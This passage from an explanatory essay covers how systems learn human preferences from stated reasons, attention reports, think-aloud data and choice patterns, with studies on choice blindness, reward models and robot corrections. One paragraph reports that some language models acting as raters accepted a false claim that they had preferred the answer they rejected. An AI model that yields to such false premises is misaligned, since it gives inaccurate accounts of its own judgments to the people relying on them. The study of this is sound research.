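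This system can only ask about details it already knows how to edit. To find missing ones, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use the robot's own best attempt as the foil. Their method, ALGAE, works in a loop:

1. The robot learns a reward function from a demonstration and finds the best path under it.
2. A language model compares this path with the demonstration and names one feature that explains the difference.
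3. The language model writes code to measure that feature, and the robot learns a new reward function that includes it.
4. The loop repeats until the robot's path is close enough to the demonstration.

In one test, a simulated arm had to carry coffee without passing over a laptop. When the researchers moved the goal, ALGAE scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 (the worst path) to 1 (the best). The score was 0.53 when a language model proposed features without seeing the two paths, so seeing the contrast between them seems to have helped a lot. It didn't always help, though. The scores were 0.53 and 0.50 when the arm had to avoid a person who had moved.

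ALGAE never asks the demonstrator anything, and the language model supplies the most plausible reason instead. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when its assumptions match what the person wants. They also used the true features to decide when to stop, which a household robot couldn't do. Showing the demonstrator both paths and asking "What is wrong with mine?" could solve both problems. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) takes a step in this direction by revising the features using the user's own language as well as demonstrations.

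### Written reasons for preferring an answer

People who compare chatbot answers can explain themselves in ordinary sentences. Much of the early enthusiasm for training on such explanations, though, came from reasons that language models had written. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, trained a model to favour the winning answer and also to reproduce a written reason for the preference. For each comparison, they minimised

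$$-\log P(\text{preference}) - \gamma \log P(\text{reason} \mid \text{preference})$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the reasons count. On one dataset, the model needed about 3,000 comparisons to beat its starting point 60% of the time, according to GPT-4o. Without reasons, it needed about 9,000.

In their main experiments, Just and colleagues had the model they were training write the reasons itself after seeing which answer won, so the reasons couldn't reveal why a particular rater had chosen that answer. They may have worked by drawing attention to generally desirable qualities. Vague reasons about clarity or conciseness led to faster learning than detailed ones. On the same dataset, the model's answers averaged 364 characters when it trained with reasons and 2,021 when it trained without them.

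In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran a more relevant test with reasons written by people. They trained one model to write a human-style reason and then name the better answer, and another to name the better answer straight away. They then measured how often each picked the right answer on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

| What the model produces | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and coding |
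|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then verdict | 88.1% | 94.4% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| Verdict only | 90.0% | 96.1% | 80.0% | 93.1% | 90.9% |

The reasons made the model worse overall. They helped only in hard chat, which compares good answers with great ones. A bare label should be least informative there, but a two-point gap between two models could easily be chance. Conventional reward models, which score each answer without writing anything, did better than both, at 91.5% to 94.1%.

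The human reasons may still have been informative. The model had to write its own reason before every verdict, and a bad one could lead it to the wrong answer. A fairer test would use the human reasons in training and let the model give a score directly. A larger dataset for such a test already exists. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons, each with at least three annotators, and asked every annotator for a reason of 10 to 50 words.

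People could also state what matters before anyone compares the answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) criticises preference data for leaving out how the two answers differ. It found that language models labelled pairs better when first given a description of the relevant preference. The descriptions also helped the researchers avoid training on pairs with conflicting preferences, which had led their reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting.

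The most recent test of human reasons comes from robotics. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons between a simulated vehicle's paths, with tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path" explaining each choice. They trained a reward model to predict both the choice and the tags, then used it with a task reward to train the vehicle. Some versions also used regularisation, which here penalises rewards that are large or change abruptly. Three people then judged the resulting paths without knowing which version had produced them.

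| Reward model's training | How often judges preferred its paths (human reward weighted at 0.1) | The same at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Choices, regularised | 68% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons, regularised | 67% | 80% |

Regularisation did at least as well without any reasons, and adding reasons to it made no difference to the judges, so the reasons may be less valuable than they appear from the first two rows. The tags may have helped mainly by stopping the model from overfitting a small dataset, which regularisation does without asking people for reasons.

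Nayak and colleagues may also have lost some of the information in the tags, because their model had to predict them from the winning path alone. "Shorter path" describes a difference between two paths, and the same path can be shorter than one alternative and longer than another. A model that predicted the tags from both paths might learn more from the same answers.

### When a good reason misleads

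The deciding feature may be missing from the system's list. Suppose the shopper chose the dull pack because it can be resealed, but the robot offers only price, quantity and packaging as possible reasons. The shopper picks "packaging" as the closest, and the robot becomes 86% sure that they dislike flashy designs. It will then avoid flashy packs even if they can be resealed. The "I don't know" answer in Basu and colleagues' study would prevent this mistake, but the robot still wouldn't learn that a feature was missing. A "something else" answer would reveal the missing feature's existence, just as "none of these" can reveal a missing option.

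Free descriptions avoid the fixed list, but the system still has to connect the words to something it can measure. To create new comparisons, it also has to vary that feature. Peng and colleagues note that swapping the toxicity of two pieces of text is much harder than swapping the colour of two mushrooms. Some preferences may not break down into features at all. They give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about size, colour or bounciness.

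A reason can also sound sensible and be wrong. In Basu and colleagues' simulations, making users' reasons completely random lowered performance only to about the level of comparisons without reasons. The damage was much greater when Just and colleagues gave their model reasons that belonged to other comparisons. That model beat the one given the original reasons less than 1% of the time. When they reversed the meaning of the reasons, the model won 10% of the time.

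Consistent mistakes are more worrying than random ones because they don't cancel out. If shoppers say "price" whenever they aren't sure, a second "price" answer about the same pair of packs raises the robot's belief in the price explanation from 0.86 to 0.99. The robot would need to test the stated reason on a choice where the explanations predict different picks, such as one between a cheap, flashy pack and an expensive, dull one.

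Even a correct reason explains only why the chosen option beat that particular alternative. Suppose both packs are unsalted, and the shopper would never buy salted peanuts. Salt can't explain why the shopper chose the dull pack over the flashy one, so they don't mention it, however much it matters to them. Peng and colleagues' method of swapping unmentioned features is safe here because it uses only the values in the original pair, and swapping "unsalted" with "unsalted" changes nothing. They also considered a broader version that treats unmentioned features as irrelevant in general, which would teach the robot that salted peanuts are just as good.

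The robot can learn about salt by asking about another foil: "Why not the salted ones?" It may also need more comparisons to learn how much a reason matters, because "cheaper" is as vague as the "distance to the laptop" that people interpreted differently in Merker and colleagues' study. To find out how much cheaper the dull pack has to be, the robot could ask the shopper to choose again with the flashy pack priced slightly higher than the dull one, and then with both at the same price.

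## How well people can report what they considered

A shopper might tell the robot, "I looked at both packs and bought this one because it was cheaper." The first half of that sentence is about what the shopper paid attention to, and the second is about what caused the choice. Psychologists have argued for about fifty years over how much to trust such reports, and most of their doubts are about the causes people give.

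### Attention and causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked people to explain their behaviour in situations where the researchers could measure its influences. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

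In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then named the first detergent that came to mind, and did the same for other categories. Memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the matching answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

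Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people don't observe the causes of their choices but pick causes that seem plausible, and are right when the real cause is plausible. In another experiment that supports this account, students read a harrowing scene from a novel, either with or without a description of a messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86% said it had added to the scene's emotional impact, but leaving it out made no detectable difference. Students who had read the scene without the description predicted almost the same effect that the others reported, so reading it seems to have given people no special insight into its effect on them.

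The studies have weaknesses, many of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who said they named Tide because their mother used it may have been right about that cause but missed another.

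More importantly for the robot, Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person knows "the focus of his attention at any given point in time". By their account, the shopper can tell which packs they were looking at, but probably not why they chose the dull one.

Ericsson and Simon turned this concession into a theory of when to believe people in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), and developed it further in a 1984 book. Information that someone attends to enters short-term memory, which holds only a few items, so new ones soon push it out. Some of it reaches long-term memory, but storing a new item there takes about eight to ten seconds. People can report accurately only what they attended to and still remember. When asked about anything else, they have to infer the answer. The people judging stockings had probably never thought about position, so they had no memory of it.

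Ericsson and Simon distinguish a *think-aloud report*, in which people say what is passing through their minds during a task, from a *retrospective report*, which they give afterwards. They distinguish both from an explanation. Saying a thought aloud should slow people down slightly without changing what they think, but explaining it makes them attend to information they might otherwise have ignored, which can change what they do next.

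On this theory, "Which packs did you look at?" should get more reliable answers than "Why did you buy that one?" The second question can still get an accurate answer, because a shopper who consciously thought "this one is cheaper" can report that thought, and it may well have been the cause. But a shopper can report every thought correctly and still miss an influence, as the people judging stockings did.

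The theory also predicts that people will leave things out. They may not mention steps that have become automatic, or an idea that led straight to an action before they could put it into words. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol (a record of what someone said while thinking) is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". A shopper's mention of the dull pack is good evidence that they considered it, but they may have considered it without mentioning it.

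### Checking reports against other records

Researchers have mostly tested reports of attention and reports of causes separately, so the evidence that one is more reliable than the other is indirect. Abdul-Muhmin (2006), in *An Experimental Study of the Accuracy of Consumers’ Self-Reports*, tested reports of attention. Participants made two decisions using software that recorded how they looked up information, then described their search in a questionnaire. For both decisions, most people whose recordings showed a particular search strategy also reported using it. However, someone can describe their general strategy correctly and still forget which options they looked at.

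People seem to forget the details of their reasoning quickly. In *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989), 24 students solved four kinds of problem. They thought aloud during some problems and reported their thoughts immediately after others. For some of the later reports, students could see only their answer, and for others they could see the original problem again. The table shows how many early reasoning steps they mentioned per problem.

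| Task | Thinking aloud | Afterwards, seeing only their answer | Afterwards, seeing the problem again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 3.6 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Anagrams | 7.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Choosing between gambles | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Visual puzzles | 5.1 | 2.1 | 5.1 |

When students saw only their answer, they mentioned at most half as many early steps as they did when thinking aloud. But they mentioned the last steps before choosing a gamble about as often, at 1.0 per problem compared with 0.9. If shopping works the same way, later reports are most likely to leave out the options that people rejected first. This would add to the omissions Carson and Louviere warn about, where people don't list options they were unlikely to choose.

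When people saw the problem again, they reported many of the missing steps, but they may not have remembered all of them. In the addition task, students reported more early steps afterwards than they had when thinking aloud. Russo and colleagues suspect that the students worked through the sum again and reported what they must have done. The researchers had no perfect record of what the students thought, so some of the extra steps may have been ones the students took but didn't have time to say aloud.

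A reminder that restores some memories but creates false ones can leave the robot worse off. Suppose a shopper bought the flashy pack and, as before, had a 50% chance of having seen the dull one, with $\beta = 2$. If 40% of the shoppers who saw the dull pack have forgotten it and nobody has a false memory of it, the robot's belief that the shopper likes flashy packs is 0.88 after "I saw it" and 0.56 after "I did not". Now suppose the robot first shows shoppers a photo of the shelf, after which only 10% of those who saw the dull pack deny it, but 30% of those who missed it say they saw it. The beliefs become 0.73 and 0.53, so the robot learns less from the answer even though fewer people have forgotten.

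### When the question changes the choice

*Reactivity* is a change in someone's thinking or choice caused by asking them to report on it. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies that compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on average performance, although it tended to slow people down. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts did change performance, usually for the better. Both results fit the theory Ericsson had proposed with Simon.

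An average effect of zero can hide effects in opposite directions. In Russo and colleagues' experiment, thinking aloud lowered students' accuracy by 14 percentage points when they added numbers. It raised accuracy by 20 points when they chose which of two gambles was worth more on average, such as a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts no change in accuracy on the gambles. Russo and colleagues suggest that students may have done the tedious multiplication more carefully because someone was listening. Performance on some tasks also changed when students knew they would have to report their thoughts afterwards.

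Later studies found other exceptions. In Fox and Charness's *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes* (2010), thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on a standard test of visual reasoning. Godfroid and Spino (2015) point out in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking* that finding no significant difference between speaking and silent groups does not show that the groups perform equally well. Showing that requires a separate test of equivalence. In their study of people reading in English, thinking aloud had no effect on comprehension but slightly improved recognition of new words.

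More careful choices are useful only if the robot accounts for the extra care. Suppose that asking questions raises how often a shopper picks the better of two packs from 70% to 90%. In the Boltzmann-rational model, this makes $\beta$ about 2.6 times as large. If the robot then uses this higher $\beta$ for purchases made without questions, it will infer too much from them. Asking for reasons may have had this effect in Basu and colleagues' pilot study.

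Asking for reasons may also change what people prefer. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Students who had first analysed why they felt as they did agreed with the experts less than students who had not. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Both those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every attribute of every course made choices that matched expert opinion less well than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to criteria that aren't the best to use. If so, a system that asks about every feature of every option could lead people to weigh features they would otherwise have sensibly ignored.

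Agreement with experts is a questionable standard here, because someone can like a jam that experts dislike without being mistaken. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that attitudes formed by thinking about reasons might be better informed, though they suspect that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone. Either way, if the robot asks the shopper for reasons before the purchase, it may learn what the shopper prefers after analysing their reasons, which may differ from their preference on an ordinary shopping trip.

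### Defending an answer they did not choose

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people who rate chatbot answers would notice if someone switched their choice. The method comes from experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that the option they receive isn't the one they chose. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the switches as they happened.

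Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of answers. After some choices, Wu showed them one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked why they had chosen it. In four of the 20 trials, this was the answer they had rejected. People objected in only 18 of the 200 switched trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants didn't object to any of their four switches.

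One participant saw two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The screen then displayed the other explanation, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Language models then sorted the 200 written reasons by the answer each seemed to describe, and Wu reports that every classification was checked manually.

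| What the person wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the switched answer | 42 | 21% |
| Gave a vague reason that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

When people failed to object to a switched answer, they weren't always inventing their reasons. More of the reasons fitted the answer they had chosen than the one on the screen, which suggests that people often still remembered something of the original. Sometimes they may have noticed the switch and decided not to mention it. In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switch, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

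Even so, in 42 of the 200 switched trials, people gave specific reasons for preferring an answer they had just rejected. When people didn't object to the switch, their reasons were no different in length or timing from those they gave for their real choices, so neither measure would help a system identify the false ones. This shows that people can give a detailed and sincere-sounding reason without remembering what led to their choice, but not that reasons are usually false when nobody switches the answers.

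The result also casts some doubt on whether people report attention reliably, because many participants accepted a false statement about which answer they had picked, even though they had just read both. But they saw the choice stated as a fact, without the other answer on the screen. Many more might have got it right if they had seen both answers and been asked which one they chose. Wu notes that professional rating software often keeps both answers visible.

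In a separate experiment, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in an existing dataset to measure how wrong labels affect reward models trained on them. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores that a small model gave to better and worse answers. Halving the gap for a larger model took 33%. The small model still picked the better answer almost as often. Its accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 2.5 points with 20%.

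The Boltzmann-rational model explains how the gap can shrink so much while accuracy barely changes. If a person picks an option with probability $p$ and a fraction $s$ of the labels are reversed at random, the data show that option winning with probability

$$p(1-s) + (1-p)s$$

Suppose two packs differ in reward by 1 and $\beta = 2$, so that the shopper picks the better one 88% of the time. With 16% of the labels reversed, the better pack is recorded as the choice only 76% of the time. A robot that doesn't account for the errors infers a difference of 0.57 instead of 1. It underestimates how strongly the shopper prefers the better pack, but still correctly infers which pack they prefer.

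Labeling errors do more damage when they fall on the closest pairs. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score, the small model ranked the two answers differently in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the clearest pairs instead. This test exaggerates the harm from human uncertainty, because Wu made all the labels on the closest pairs wrong, while someone who can't tell two answers apart should still be right about half the time.

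The two experiments are also less closely connected than they seem. Ordinary rating software records the click before it asks for any explanation, so defending the wrong answer afterwards doesn't change the label. But a system that also learns from the explanation can be misled. From the example about Lucifer, it might learn that the person likes an answer because it contains a particular fact, when the answer they chose didn't contain that fact.

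### Turning speech into data

The best time to learn what people are considering may be while they are considering it, but this means processing a great deal of speech. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people thinking aloud as they played the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Another 60 played without instructions to speak.

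A speech recognition model transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a map of the player's search. Each point on the map is a set of numbers the player could still use, and each line is an operation they considered. For example, if a player who starts with 1, 3, 4 and 6 says "three times four is twelve", a line goes from that set to 1, 6 and 12. Other lines from the same point show what else the player considered.

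Two of the researchers each mapped 50 transcripts by hand, taking 8 hours and 15 minutes on average. At that speed, mapping all 4,947 usable recordings would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the seven models they tested, mapped them in under two hours for $74, or about 1.5 cents per recording. Its maps agreed with the human ones less closely than the two humans agreed with each other, but Wurgaft and colleagues judged them good enough to study patterns across thousands of recordings. Errors would matter more if a robot were acting on a single shopper's transcript.

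The maps showed alternatives that people never seemed to consider. Some problems can be solved only by using division. With 1, 3, 4 and 6, for instance, the only solution is $6 \div (1 - 3 \div 4)$. People solved 20% of these problems and 59% of the others, and 47% of those who failed never tried division. Their final answers alone couldn't have shown whether they had overlooked division or tried it unsuccessfully. But some of them may have thought of division without saying so.

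Getting people to speak was harder than processing what they said. The software prompted anyone who was too quiet, but 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings still contained nothing relevant to the game. People who thought aloud took an average of 125 seconds per problem and solved 49% of the problems, while the silent group took 118 seconds and solved 53%. The difference in accuracy was not quite statistically significant, but the silent group had only 60 players, so thinking aloud may still have slightly reduced accuracy.

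The Game of 24 has a correct answer, whereas the robot has to learn how people decide when the answer depends on what they like. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this, using data from 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. A language model proposed small programs to predict each person's choices, kept the best one and tried to improve on it. It did this once using only the person's choices and once using their spoken thoughts as well. The researchers then scored the programs on ten choices the language model hadn't seen.

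The programs based on both kinds of data predicted these choices better on average, and the difference was statistically significant. Adding the spoken thoughts improved predictions for 60% of the participants. It also changed the form of the best program for 69% of them. For many, the best program went from calculating the difference in value between two gambles to first combining the gains, losses and probabilities of each gamble into an overall value.

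It is hard to tell how much of this shift came from the spoken thoughts, because Xie and colleagues don't report how often repeating the whole search on the same data would change the form of the best program. With so few choices per person, different programs may fit almost equally well, and chance could decide which one comes out best.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that a stockbroker's account of their own decisions shows self-knowledge only if it predicts those decisions better than their account of how other stockbrokers decide. As a similar control, researchers could give the language model another participant's spoken thoughts. If these helped as much as the participant's own, the improvement would come from general knowledge about how people choose gambles, which a robot could get from a panel without questioning each shopper.

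### Simulated people who think too clearly

Having a language model imitate the shopper would be even cheaper. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested a similar idea with 630 remarks from ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems. They asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice student and produce the next remark.

The model's imitations of the students' remarks were longer and more coherent than the real ones. When one student said only "Two atoms", the model produced a step-by-step solution to the whole problem. Its imitations also followed from the previous remark much more closely than the students' own remarks did. Giving the model more information about the problem and the student's work made its imitations slightly closer in meaning to the real remarks, but even wordier and more coherent.

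The model also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of the steps right, while the model's average prediction was 69% when given only the previous remark and 83% when given the full context. A smaller model showed the same bias. These results don't prove that realistic imitation is impossible, since Borchers and colleagues used simple instructions and did not train the models on real think-aloud data, and newer models may do better.

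If simulated shoppers gave an orderly list of the packs they had considered, explained why they rejected each one, and seldom forgot anything or trailed off, they would make a robot's questions look more useful than they are. Developers can still use simulated shoppers to find bugs in a questioning system, but they need real people to measure how often answers are wrong.

Having models rate answers in place of people doesn't avoid choice blindness either. Wu told fifteen models, in calm wording, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false statement between 4% and 33% of the time. Some of the models that objected seemed to rely on their earlier reasoning being in the conversation. When DeepSeek-R1's first reply contained only its choice, it accepted 52% of the false statements, up from 1.5%.

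### When to ask, and in what words

As soon as the shopper has chosen, and before it suggests anything new, the robot should ask what they considered. A pack that the shopper dismissed at a glance may never have reached long-term memory, and they could have forgotten it by the checkout. For a longer task, such as planning a week's meals, the robot could ask after each decision or invite the person to think aloud. If software already records what people look at or where they move the mouse, developers can compare the answers with that record.

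A shopper who expects questions may choose differently, so the robot should ask about only a random sample of purchases. Russo and colleagues recommend a silent control group for the same reason. If the shopper chooses more consistently when they expect questions, the robot can use a separate $\beta$ for those purchases.

The robot should word its questions so that they are hard to answer without remembering. Ericsson and Simon compare three ways of learning that someone used a particular step to solve a problem. A "yes" to "Did you use this step?" is the weakest evidence, since anyone can say yes. Naming the step when asked which ones they used is stronger evidence, and mentioning it without prompting is the strongest. The robot should begin with "Which packs did you look at?" and ask about the dull pack by name only if the shopper doesn't mention it. It could occasionally name a pack that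 wasn't on the shelf. The share of people who claim to have seen that pack would give a rough estimate of how often people invent memories, which the robot needs for its update rule.

Questions should be about what happened. A shopper can't answer "Would you have bought the dull pack if it had been in a nicer bag?" from memory, because they would have to predict their own behaviour. If the robot needs to know, it should offer them that choice. It also shouldn't tell the shopper what they did, as in "You compared the two packs, so what decided it?", because people may accept the statement and base an explanation on it.

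The robot should ask for reasons last, because giving them may change what the shopper says next. "What did you notice about the flashy pack before you put it back?" is a better opening question than "Why didn't you buy it?" because it asks for something the shopper may remember. If the robot does ask why, it should show both packs and mark the one the shopper bought, so that the shopper at least explains the choice they actually made.

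## Learning the alternatives without asking

Questions interrupt people, and even well-worded ones get some wrong answers. A system may be able to learn the alternatives without asking. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot generates clumsier versions of the path a person showed it, but these are guesses at what else the person could have done. Other systems log the options they displayed, track what people looked at, infer what they paid attention to from patterns in their choices, or build imagined alternatives into their model of what a preference means.

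### Logging what was on display

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm whose operator wears a headset. Every half second, the robot proposes its next 1.5 seconds of movement, and the headset draws the proposal as a coloured trail over the real workspace. If the operator foresees a mistake, they hold down a trigger and steer the arm themselves, while the robot keeps displaying new proposals without carrying them out. When the operator finds the latest proposal acceptable, they release the trigger and the robot resumes control.

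The robot treats that last proposal as accepted and every earlier one during the takeover as a rejected alternative. It pairs each rejected proposal $A^-$ with $A^+$, the arm's actual movement over the next 1.5 seconds from the same position. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{demo}} - \lambda \log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[\ell(A^-) - \ell(A^+)]\right)}$$

averaged over the pairs. Here $\ell(A)$ measures how badly the robot's learned controller reproduces movement $A$, $L_{\text{demo}}$ is the same measure for the original demonstrations, and $\lambda$ sets how much the pairs count. The second term is the Boltzmann-rational model for two options, with $-\ell$ in place of reward.

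Jiang and colleagues tested the method on four real tasks, such as folding a towel and cooking a carrot. Robots trained this way succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 44% for robots that imitated corrections from operators without headsets. With a larger pretrained controller and three of the tasks, the success rates were 77% and 58%. In each comparison, the two groups of robots differed both in how operators made corrections and in how the robots learned from them. A smaller experiment separated these two differences. Its results, averaged over the four tasks, were as follows.

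| Corrections from | Imitation only | With rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Operators without the headset | 37% | 31% |
| Operators with the headset | 40% | 54% |
| A mixture of both | 52% | 12% |

Rejected proposals helped only when every operator could see them. We would expect this if overriding an option is informative only when the operator can see it. But operators without the headset also tended to step in later, so their corrections included more recovery from mistakes, which may explain the difference. Each average comes from only 100 attempts, so the drop from 37% to 31% could be chance. The drop to 12% is much too large to be chance, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain it. Imitating the mixed corrections, without using any rejected proposals, did almost as well as the full method.

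Even with the headset, an operator who is busy steering may not weigh a new proposal every half second. The robot infers rejection when the operator keeps holding the trigger, but they may just want to finish grasping the carrot. Suppose a takeover lasts five seconds, and the robot makes ten proposals, starting at the moment of takeover, and labels nine of them as rejected. If its proposals were acceptable from three seconds in, three of those labels are wrong. A wrong label does little damage if the proposal closely resembles what the operator did, because the two losses then nearly cancel.

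The log also leaves out the proposal that made the operator take over, which is the one they most clearly rejected. The robot pairs only proposals it makes after the takeover.

Research on attention gives some reason to doubt that people notice everything in front of them. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, had 84 infantry personnel and 87 civilians monitor security footage, and 66% missed something conspicuous and unexpected in the area they were watching. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews evidence that drivers using augmented-reality displays are less likely to see pedestrians crossing the road. Neither result applies directly, because the robot's operator expects the proposals, and the drivers missed things on the road, not on the display. But an operator concentrating on the carrot could plausibly miss a change in a coloured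 trail.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes an earlier method that makes a bolder assumption. A person sees a simulated car's predicted path and can correct it before anything goes wrong. The system then assumes that the person would prefer the same correction at several later points on that path, which the car never reached. Using points further along the path covers a larger number of dangerous situations, but more of the assumed preferences are wrong. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing movements from a position the arm had actually reached.

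A log of movements doesn't show why someone intervened. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording the purpose of a correction along with the proposed and executed actions, because pulling a robot arm away from danger teaches it something different from showing it how to finish the task. The operator could indicate the purpose by pressing one of two buttons, but that again means asking them a question.

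### Tracking what people read

Logging seems easier for a pair of chatbot answers, because the rater only has to read them. *Tracing How Annotators Think* examined how thoroughly people read such pairs. In the study, 300 people each compared ten pairs, using software that blurred all the text except where they pointed the mouse.

People went back and reread something in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. They also skipped an average of 22 words in rejected answers and 16 in chosen ones, mostly towards the end. Many seem to have made up their minds partway through and then checked the answer they liked.

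Someone who finds a serious error in the first sentence and stops reading has still considered that answer and rejected it. Their label is good evidence about the error, but not about the sentences they didn't reach. A reward model trained on the whole text may learn to penalize those sentences too.

For example, suppose the rejected answer has a worse opening than the other answer, by 1 unit of reward, but ends with a useful warning. The warning is worth 1 if the rater values such warnings, and the system assigns a 50% probability to that. Let $\beta = 2$. If the rater read everything and values warnings, the answers are equally good and they reject this one half the time. If they read everything and don't value warnings, they reject it 88% of the time. The rejection therefore lowers the probability that they value warnings to $0.50/(0.50 + 0.88) = 0.36$. If they never reached the warning,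 the probability should stay at 0.50. If half of raters get that far and the system can't tell which, it should be 0.44.

A reading record can show which passages someone skipped, if the mouse follows their eyes. But people can rest the mouse on a sentence without taking it in. The blurring may also have changed how people read, since some participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down. Raters who read more of the words were no more likely to agree with each other, so skipping doesn't seem to make judgments much less consistent.

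In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded people's mouse movements and, through a webcam, their gaze as they read unblurred answers. In 695 comparisons, models that used only the text correctly predicted people's preferences about 55% of the time, and a model that also used the mouse and gaze data was right 64% of the time. The mouse followed the eyes closely when people had to scroll through a long answer, but only weakly when the answer was short, so mouse movements alone are a poor guide to what someone read in a short answer.

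Predicting what someone prefers also differs from recovering what they considered. People tend to spend longer on answers they like, so a long look may result from the preference rather than from careful comparison. The system would need to model how the record depends on taste, as it would with shoppers who report only the packs they liked. Chang and colleagues also warn that their results could encourage companies to track people without consent.

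### Inferring attention from choices

Economists often have no record of what people noticed, so they try to infer it from choices. Masatlioglu and colleagues pointed out that this can't work without some restriction on what people may have overlooked. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (*Revealed Attentional Interference*, 2026) note that the problem remains when choices vary from one occasion to the next. Someone who buys product A 70% of the time and product B 30% of the time may have noticed only A on 70% of occasions and only B on the rest.

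Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A Random Attention Model*, rule out such explanations with one fairly weak assumption. Let $\mu(T \mid S)$ be the probability that a person considers exactly the options in $T$ when the menu is $S$. For every option $x$ that is in $S$ but not in $T$, they assume that

$$\mu(T \mid S) \le \mu(T \mid S \setminus \{x\})$$

where $S \setminus \{x\}$ is the menu without $x$. They call this *monotonic attention*. The idea is that possible consideration sets compete for a person's attention, so removing an option from the menu can't make people less likely to consider a set that didn't include it.

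Under this assumption, if removing B from the menu makes someone choose A less often, they prefer A to B. Each time they choose A, they have either considered B or not. Removing B can't reduce the number of times they choose A without considering B. So if they choose A less often overall, they must sometimes have considered B and still chosen A.

Cattaneo and colleagues illustrate this with an online shopper who likes C best, then A, then B. The shopper usually uses a search engine that lists B first, then A, then C, and shows three products on a laptop, two on a tablet and one on a phone. Sometimes the shopper uses another search engine that lists them in a different order. The resulting choices are as follows.

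| Products available | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| A and B | 85% | 15% | |
| A and C | 15% | | 85% |
| B and C | | 30% | 70% |

When B disappears from the full menu, A's share falls from 50% to 15%, because C moves up into view on the tablet. The test correctly shows that the shopper prefers A to B, but not where C ranks. *Logit attention*, a more restrictive model that gives each possible consideration set a fixed weight, also fits these numbers perfectly. It ranks all three products, but wrongly ranks C last when C is the shopper's favourite.

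Even the assumption of monotonic attention can fail. Suppose a large display for B draws shoppers into an aisle, where they pick up A without considering B. Removing B would then reduce sales of A, and the test would wrongly imply that shoppers prefer A to B.

The test also needs many choices by the same person, or by people with the same tastes, from menus with and without particular options. Five products can form 26 menus of two or more. Cattaneo and colleagues simulated 50 to 400 choices from each, or at least 1,300 in total. A supermarket's purchase records might contain enough variation.

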